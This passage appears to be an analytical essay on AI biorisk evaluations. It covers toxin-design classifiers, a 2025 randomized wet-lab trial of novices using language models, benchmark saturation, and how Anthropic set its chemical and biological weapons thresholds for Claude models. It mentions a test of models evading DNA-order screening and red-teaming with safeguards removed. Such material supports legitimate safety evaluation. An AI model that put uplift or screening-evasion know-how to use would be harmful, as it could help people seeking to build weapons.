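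The classifier did much worse on random sequences with the same lengths and overall composition as real toxins, labelling 57.1% of them toxic. If none of them would actually be toxic, its specificity on this group is 42.9% and its J is 0.36. However, the check for resemblance to natural proteins rejected all but one of the 1,893 random sequences, and the classifier labelled the remaining one non-toxic. The combined checks are therefore good at excluding random sequences.

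A harder case is a sequence that looks natural and has the typical composition of a toxin but isn't toxic. Ordinary proteins and random sequences don't test for this. Proteins that closely resemble toxins but are known to be inactive would be a better control. Without one, the share of false alarms among the flagged sequences remains unknown.

The checks can also miss real toxins. About 17% of the known toxins fail the test for resemblance to natural proteins, and the classifier misses 6.8%. A model that reproduced every known toxin exactly would therefore score only about 76–83%. Wrong answer keys limit scores on Humanity's Last Exam in a similar way.

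The ranking of models is more dependable than the scores. When Quan and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier, the order of ten models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.988), although the second classifier recognised only 33.6% of the known toxins. But both versions used the same check for resemblance to natural proteins, which largely determines the order, so the two rankings aren't independent. A stricter version of that check cut one model's score from 25.2% to 4.8%. It would also have rejected about a third of the known toxins, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the true rate.

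Quan and colleagues also asked five language models to judge one model's responses. The best of the five identified only 17.5% of the 320 responses that had passed all the checks. The researchers conclude that language models can't replace specialised biological tools, which is plausible because judging a protein's structure from its sequence alone is very difficult. But they treated the tools' unconfirmed predictions as correct, so the disagreement can't show whether the tools or the language models were wrong.

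Laboratory tests could settle that, but testing toxins would be unsafe. An evaluator could instead ask models to design harmless proteins with an easily measured function, apply similar computer checks, then make and test some of the designs that passed and some that failed. This would show how often the checks correctly predict whether proteins designed by language models work. Applying the result to toxins would still require assuming, as with any proxy task, that findings from the harmless case carry over to the dangerous one.

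## Laboratory results as the reference standard: the 2025 novice trial

A laboratory trial measures what people accomplish with a model's help, whereas answer keys, expert labels and computer predictions are used to assess what the model writes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

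The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks separate. They set a goal for each task but gave no protocol, and the only teaching was safety training and, for both groups, four hours on how to use language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so such filters can't explain the result.

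The reference standard was a measurement of each sample, assessed by staff who didn't know which group the sample came from. The researchers still had to choose the pass mark. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because the limited supplies they had provided made the original too demanding. Even fewer participants might have passed under the original mark.

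### An endpoint that few participants reached

Hong and colleagues chose completion of a core sequence of three tasks, including cell culture, as the trial's primary endpoint, the outcome designated in advance as the main test. Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more finishers in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate.

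The choice of endpoint made sense. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that someone who fails any one of the core tasks can't make a virus. But a trial can't easily detect a moderate effect using an endpoint that hardly anyone reaches.

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At those rates, with about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of producing a statistically significant result (90% power). The internet group's actual rate was about a third of the assumed one. At that rate, the model group would have needed 13 finishers, or 17%, for significance. If the models had doubled the completion rate, about ten people in the model group would have finished, too few for a significant difference.

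The usual approximation shows how strongly the required size depends on the endpoint:

participants per group ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models, and 8.6 is the factor for 90% power with the one-sided 5% test that the researchers used. The last column of the table gives the result for a 1.4-fold increase over the internet group's rate.

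| Endpoint | With models | Internet only | People per group needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | about 75 |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | about 540 |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | about 930 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | about 1,800 |

A 1.4-fold increase adds 22 percentage points to the cell culture rate but less than three points to the rate for the full sequence. The trial had about enough participants to detect such an increase in cell culture, but it would have needed more than twenty times as many to detect it in the full sequence.

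Chance also had a large effect on the results because success clustered in a few people. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting the third core task. If success on the second and third tasks had otherwise been independent, only about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have completed the sequence. The actual rates were higher, so the primary endpoint probably depended heavily on how many unusually able novices each group happened to include.

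### Progress short of completion

The difference in cell culture success was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Equal numbers remained in the two groups, so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the researchers tested several tasks, both among all participants and in this subgroup, without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weaker evidence of an effect. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

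Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of these steps, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the model group than in the control group. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) These 21 results aren't independent, since a participant must pass the early steps to reach the later ones. A further analysis used only how far each participant got, and estimated the probability that the models helped at 81–96%, depending on the task.

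Partial progress matters if more time would have turned it into completion. Hong and colleagues think it might have, because many novices failed to begin meaningful work and models helped novices get started. However, the only step on which the model group did worse was the final step of the second core task, so models may help novices start without helping them finish.

### What the intervals rule out

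The model group's completion rate for the core sequence was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For a typical single task of this kind, a Bayesian analysis gave an estimated success rate 1.42 times as high with a model, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the matching upper limits are a coincidence). The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. This analysis combines all five tasks, assuming that the effects are similar but not identical, and allows for differences in participants' skill. The researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

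Both intervals make a threefold improvement unlikely. They leave open that the models more than doubled success and also that they reduced it.

The trial was more decisive about absolute success rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions of 77 forecasters. Their median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish within the eight weeks. Only four of the 77 participants in the model group finished, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's true rate and is very hard to reconcile with a rate of 27%. The two predictions also imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, and the trial didn't rule that out.

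*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a remedy, deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would cause concern. It gives a fivefold increase as an example and calls for at least 95% power to detect it. If a result is not significant, it recommends an equivalence test to check whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. By the approximation above, adjusted for 95% power, detecting a fivefold increase from 6.6% would have required only about 45 people per group. The trial was therefore underpowered for a doubling but not for a fivefold increase. Both intervals exclude a fivefold increase, although Hong and colleagues had set no such limit in advance.

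However, a ratio is hard to use as a common measure. If 55% of people complete a task unaided, the success rate can rise at most 1.8-fold, whereas if 1% do, it could rise 50-fold. The estimate of 1.42 averages over tasks with very different room for improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI, as a sign of a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this could happen by chance. If the true unaided success rate were 2%, a control group of 76 would have no successes about one time in five.

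### Why written tests gave a different impression

The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and VCT. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Zhang and colleagues had also found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall on written tasks as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

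These findings are consistent with the trial, because a model that beats specialists may still add little if novices do well without it. In cell culture, more than half of the internet group succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected for a task thought to require a mentor, so models had less room to improve the results.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to ask the right question or notice a wrong answer. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a beginner may not know which facts are relevant. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a picture can help diagnose a failed experiment. People who used models more did not do better at cell culture, but that is weak evidence against this explanation, since participants who were struggling may have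 asked for help more often.

Hands-on skill is another possible explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which would make sense if watching someone work teaches things that text can't. The novices' limitations can't be the whole explanation, though. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of AI agents in which scores on questions about a field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

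Some participants failed simply because the models gave them wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at a part of the second core task that required no hands-on skill, choosing materials and a method. The original paper had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) went on to pass the task. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and by their last attempt only 29 were using a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, up to 41% succeeded at the bench.

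If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have passed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The internet group also had to make the same choice, without any models, and passed the task slightly more often. Recoding that group's results in the same way would show whether the models' advice was worse than what people found for themselves or merely no better.

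Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so the 2025 result is less reassuring about current models. These improvements don't show that novices would now succeed, because a novice who gets correct advice on one step still has to do the rest of the work.

### When a safe task predicts a hazardous one

Every task in the trial was a proxy task. Active Site says the trial's harmless virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some procedures and did not ask anyone to combine the steps. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus would face, all at once, the difficulties that the trial removed or reduced.

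If novices fail at an easier proxy task, they would probably fail at the hazardous one too, at least in the same amount of time. Success on the proxy would be much weaker evidence of danger. This reasoning applies to success rates but not to uplift. Models might help little with an easy task that people can learn from videos and a great deal with a hard one that has little guidance online, or they might fail at the hard one. A small uplift on the proxy therefore does not limit how large the uplift on the hazardous task could be.

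Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected success on the trial's safe tasks to correlate strongly with the ability to make an influenza virus. But these forecasters had overestimated novices' success on those tasks. The 17 virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off. Their median predictions were 30% for novices without models and 40% for novices with them, though the group is too small to show that virologists are worse forecasters in general.

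Vaccaro and colleagues want measurement to replace such judgements. Their proposal has three parts:

- Researchers describe every task on the same set of dimensions, then calculate an index of how similar any two tasks are.
- They test whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks within a stated range of similarity, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25.
- They publish the descriptions and similarity values, so that later studies can place new proxies on the same scale.

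R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, and researchers calculate "out-of-sample" R² on data they did not use to build the prediction. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. That is a modest requirement, since the typical error would still be about 87% as large as it would be without the proxy.

The proposal would replace an unstated assumption with one that others can check. A weak proxy would fail on safe tasks before anyone relied on it for a dangerous one. But nobody can ethically test the final extrapolation, from safe tasks to the hazardous task. The extrapolation works only if the index includes whatever makes the hazardous task difficult, which may be too sensitive to publish.

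A proxy can also predict who succeeds without predicting how much models help. A careful student may do well at two tasks even if a model gives good advice on one and bad advice on the other. In the 2025 trial, the model group's success rate was 1.25 times that of the internet group in cell culture, 0.85 times in the second core task and 1.5 times in the third. Much of this spread is probably noise, but it is not evidence that uplift on one safe task reliably predicts uplift on another. A validation study should therefore test whether a proxy predicts the difference between groups, not only individual scores.

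### The case for cheaper evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests run on a computer, laboratory trials, and actual attacks or near-misses. SecureBio accepts that a good laboratory trial is more convincing than a computer test, but argues that evaluators can run tests on every new model, compare the results and sometimes rule out a danger. If a model does badly on a test after a serious effort to draw out its abilities, it probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need.

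That last argument is now much weaker because models pass the tests. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai says that models have outperformed human experts on many biology tests and that scores on many of the tests are close to the maximum. Once all models score highly on a test, it can't show that any of them is safe. Righetti concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess risk.

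SecureBio and Righetti also disagree about cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that a well-powered trial costs millions. Righetti gives a cost of $1.9 million for the 2025 trial, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Running an existing test on another model is much cheaper than repeating a trial, but Righetti replies that a test may become too easy within months, which raises its cost per year of use. SecureBio builds tests and Righetti helped run the trial, so each is defending a familiar method.

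Tests have a clearer advantage in speed. Developers have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took eight weeks after a long preparation, and its results appeared six months later. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the tests used in between are still informative. He limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

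SecureBio similarly wants to find "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Researchers would identify where a model failed to help trial participants, then test newer models with questions about those failures. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues begins this work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a statistical version, a regression that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores. Estimating the weights for three benchmarks would take at least three comparable trials, and checking the predictions would take more. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together across models, so it is hard to tell which ones predict uplift.

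Some newer tests are designed to be closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because the polished figures in published papers may leave out the ambiguity scientists face daily. Cai also mentions that SecureBio has checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory. Such a check shows whether the instructions work, but not whether a beginner could follow them.

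### Trials with newer models or experienced participants

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experienced participants. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory uplift, and Rodriguez and colleagues discuss trials of more advanced models as future work.

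The lack of trials with trained people may be the more serious gap. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI. Such people might gain more from a model than novices do, because they can recognise bad advice and ask precise questions, or they might gain less, because they have less to learn. Righetti calls for pilot studies now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

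Repeating the 2025 design with newer models might also be inconclusive. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of a model group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, detecting even the 2030 difference with 90% power would take about 700 people per group. At the 2025 trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, that would cost about $17 million, though Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed, so the actual cost should be lower. Giving novices more time, as Hong and colleagues suggest, could raise completion rates enough for a much smaller trial to detect an effect.

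## From test scores to risk levels: Anthropic's weapons thresholds

In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial of novices began, Anthropic had to decide which protections to apply to Claude Opus 4. The relevant capability threshold in its policy covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons such as a pandemic pathogen. According to Epoch AI, the company applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out this risk. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could provide such help.

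### The limit in the Opus 4 trial

Anthropic based the decision on ten kinds of test, including LAB-Bench, questions about bioweapons, long virology tasks and red-teaming by experts. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of one of them, a paper-based uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

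The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set the limit for "significant additional risk" at five times that, which Epoch AI points out is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the limit. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so readers can't tell whether the limit made sense.

A limit of this kind also depends on the task and the comparison group. If people with the model scored 50%, the uplift would be twofold against a baseline of 25% and fivefold against a baseline of 10%. A harder task, less able contractors or a shorter deadline could produce the lower baseline.

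Groups this small also make the baseline estimate imprecise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), a nine-person average would have a margin of error of about 15 points. A model group that averaged 60% would then have scored between 1.5 and 6 times the true baseline, even ignoring the uncertainty in its own average.

### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

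An evaluator needs a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass to rule a risk out, and one that a harmless model would almost certainly fail to rule it in. Easy tests are useful only for ruling risks out. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide anyone through making one, but plenty of students can answer them and couldn't make a virus. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* has a section of "rule-out evaluations" for the next safety level, ASL-4.

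Bayes' theorem shows how much each result should change an evaluator's mind. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that pass and f the share of other models that pass. Then:

probability after a pass = p × s ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

probability after a failure = p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

The table starts from a probability of 20%. All the figures are invented and in per cent.

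| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 70 | 26 | 1.6 |
| Easy, but refusals turn 40% of passes into failures | 59 | 42 | 26 | 15 |
| Demanding | 60 | 5 | 75 | 9.5 |
| Demanding, with a lenient grader | 60 | 20 | 43 | 11 |

Passing the easy test barely raises the probability, but failing it lowers the probability almost to zero. Refusals don't change what a pass means, but they make a failure almost uninformative. An evaluator who didn't notice the refusals would put the probability after a failure at 1.6% when it should be 15%.

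That mistake could change the decision. Suppose leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Protection is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. An evaluator who believed the 1.6% figure would release the model without protections, while one who allowed for refusals would add them.

A faulty answer key has much the same effect as a higher pass mark. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, and that dangerous models know 85% of the answers and other models know 70%. With a sound key, a dangerous model passes 93% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.7%. If ten of the reference answers are wrong and no model ever matches them, a dangerous model's average score falls by 8.5 points, but its pass rate drops to 19%, and a failure lowers the probability only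 to 17%.

Adding more easy tests provides less evidence than it seems to. Each pass on an easy test multiplies the odds of danger by 1.4. If ten such tests were independent, passing all of them would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 88%. But benchmark scores tend to rise together as models improve, so the tenth pass may add almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Epoch AI's assessment

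Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight leading developers in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP.

Epoch AI considers VCT the most informative because its questions target tacit knowledge that someone making an animal virus would need. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. Its ProtocolQA questions concern altered protocols whose correct versions a real attacker could look up. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, perhaps because its creators wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models rather than to measure practical skill.

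By then, models had come close to the maximum score on LAB-Bench and WMDP, but not on VCT. Epoch AI found that low scores on these tests would be reassuring, but that high scores were highly ambiguous. It also identified two obstacles that the tests hardly covered: the manual skill people acquire by doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. It thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't rank it far above the other obstacles.

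Epoch AI concluded that the tests provided no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stronger protections. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's policy required protections when it couldn't rule out the danger, a standard that takes far less evidence to meet than proof of the danger. The weakness of this approach is that uninformative tests can never rule out the danger, so a developer that relied on them would have to protect every model or would eventually stop following the rule.

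Anthropic has since moved away from strict pass-or-fail thresholds. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk.

### Known and novel weapons

The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and is worded much like the threshold for Opus 4. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting world-leading specialists.

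In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks apart, and treated both as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences between the two models across its tests, and Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so the reasoning about Mythos 5.1 matters for both decisions. The table shows five of the tests used on Mythos 5.1.

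| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Grader | Comparison | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Automated scoring | None | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| VCT, with images | Answer key | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Automated scoring on five criteria | None | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | One pathogen |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts taking part | Levels of human expertise described in a rubric | None stated | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology |
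| Planning exercise on a crop disease | Independent specialists | Specialists using the same model | None stated | No reliable difference |

Anthropic assumes that the model has reached the CB-1 threshold because, it says, it is hard to be fully confident either way. For the tests where refusals would have lowered the scores, it used an earlier version of the model with safeguards removed.

The limits for the first two tests no longer separate one new model from the next. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on VCT, more than twice the expert average. Small differences between these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

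The model failed only the DNA-screening test, and this failure isn't very reassuring because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the automatic scoring may reject valid approaches. Anthropic also acknowledges that the scoring may accept designs that wouldn't produce a functional virus, which makes a pass less informative too. It plans to stop using the test.

### Why Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic's case on novel weapons relies mainly on people's judgements of the model, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. Anthropic also used two automated tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model designs RNA sequences, and its results are compared with those of 57 leading people in the field. In the other, it predicts the properties of viral shells, and the comparison includes specialised protein models.

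In the red-teaming, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped. Anthropic reports a median rating of 2 from the biologists, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Of the three chemists, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0.

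These ratings depend on the person as well as the model. The experts judged most of their own scenarios feasible, but when Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous agent under similar instructions, their plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows' result is more relevant to the CB-2 question because the experts already had some of the knowledge that the model would need to supply.

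The exercise on crop disease suggests the opposite. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered fungus. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

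Five teams are too few to show that specialists no longer matter. A grader picking two of the five submissions at random would have a one in ten chance of picking both specialist ones, so even identifying them perfectly would not have been statistically significant. Every team had the model, so the exercise could test whether expertise still helped but couldn't measure uplift. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would be impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without one.

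Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because it had few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. This is a reasonable argument if a specialist's work requires all of these skills. But failing a hard test is weaker evidence against danger than failing an easy one, because a dangerous model could also do badly on a hard test. In the invented example, the probability that the model was dangerous was 9.5% after it failed the hard test, compared with 1.6% after it failed the easy one.

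### A threshold that changed

Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold in 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among its policy changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the old test was whether a model could "significantly help" the people of concern, while the new one is whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* adds that the earlier wording referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification.

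The change seems to be more than that. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but still don't meet the new threshold. Such a model would seem to have met the old one. The same test results can therefore lead to a different risk level, much as changing the access policy reverses the ranking of hypothetical models on BioTIER.

There is a good argument for the new wording, because "significantly help" could describe any competent research assistant, even one that only finds papers faster. Substitution for a world-leading specialist gives graders something definite to compare the model with. But the new wording leaves out other routes to harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts substitution as the main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else. For example, a team that already has its specialist might work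 several times faster with a model's help.

The practical effect is smaller than one might expect from the labels. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It still restricted access to the model's dual-use research skills in biology, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards. Anthropic has thus acted on its uncertainty about CB-2 without declaring that any model has reached it.

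### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version in November with the same result on CB-2. Passages that thezvi quotes from its system card describe another 16-hour exercise, with one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is about two working days, that implies a speed-up of roughly 7.5 times, but no group worked without the model to check the graders' estimate.

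No submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were. thezvi agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2 but asks Anthropic to state what higher number would have changed the decision.

It is reasonable to ask for a limit fixed in advance, because without one a feasibility score of 5 could be cause for alarm or another modest improvement, depending on who interprets it. Fixed limits also have problems, as the 125% in the Opus 4 trial shows, and models now pass the VCT limit so easily that passing it gives Anthropic no information about a new release. Still, a developer could publish a provisional limit before each exercise and explain any later change, so that outsiders could see whether the evidence or the standard had changed.

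### The critique by Peppin and colleagues

A more basic objection is that neither the tests nor the theories behind them can support such decisions. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that a claim about risk needs both a sound threat model (an account of how AI would lead to harm) and a robust way to test it. They found that research on both is immature and often speculative, and that researchers sometimes keep their methods secret.

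One review covered four red-team studies of language models. In the first, groups of students used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. No group worked with the internet alone, so the study couldn't show that the chatbots had added anything. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI both included such a group, in studies of 45 and 100 people respectively, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. In the fourth study, Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving the sample size or the full statistics. Gryphon Scientific took part in the last three studies. Deloitte, which graded the Opus 4 trial, bought the company in April 2024.

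Peppin and colleagues also stress that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and when they wrote, no study had linked better information to success at the later steps. They recommend studying the whole process and paying more attention to models built specifically for biology.

The criticism of the methods is convincing, but it applies equally to their conclusion that current models don't meaningfully increase the risk. The studies they reviewed were small. By the approximation used for the novice trial, detecting a rise in a success rate from 20% to 40% would take about 86 people per group, nearly as many as OpenAI had in total. Evidence this weak can't establish or rule out the risk, so what a developer should do in the meantime depends on how harmful it would be to overestimate or underestimate it.

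Later obstacles also limit the absolute risk more than the relative increase. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers can produce a workable plan and 2% of those can carry it out, so that 0.2% succeed. If a model raised the share who can produce a plan to 50%, and 2% of those could still carry it out, 1% would succeed. Success would still be unlikely, but five times as likely as before. The 2% might well fall, because people who needed a model to make a plan would probably be less skilled in the laboratory.

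### An expert forecast tied to a test score

Some forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly from a test score. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

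The condition depends on both the task and the human baseline. Matching experts on WMDP or LAB-Bench, which models did earlier, wouldn't have met it, and neither would beating the average individual virologist on VCT. Members of a team can correct each other's mistakes, which is especially valuable under VCT's exact-match rule. If the Institute had chosen an individual as the baseline, models would have met the condition sooner, and the experts might have assigned it a lower risk.

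Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the team until after 2030, but SecureBio's tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Accepting the higher figure would put the risk at 1.5% a year, but the experts may have imagined a model of the 2030s, with many other abilities that o3 lacked. If a much less capable model can pass the test, passing is weaker evidence of danger than they assumed, just as a pass in the Bayesian example means less when more harmless models achieve it.

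The novice trial, in which participants could use o3, gives some support to the second view because it found no significant effect on completion of the core tasks. It doesn't justify returning to the 0.3% forecast, because the tasks were safe and today's models are stronger. The experts would need to forecast again, knowing which models had passed the test and what people had managed to do with them.
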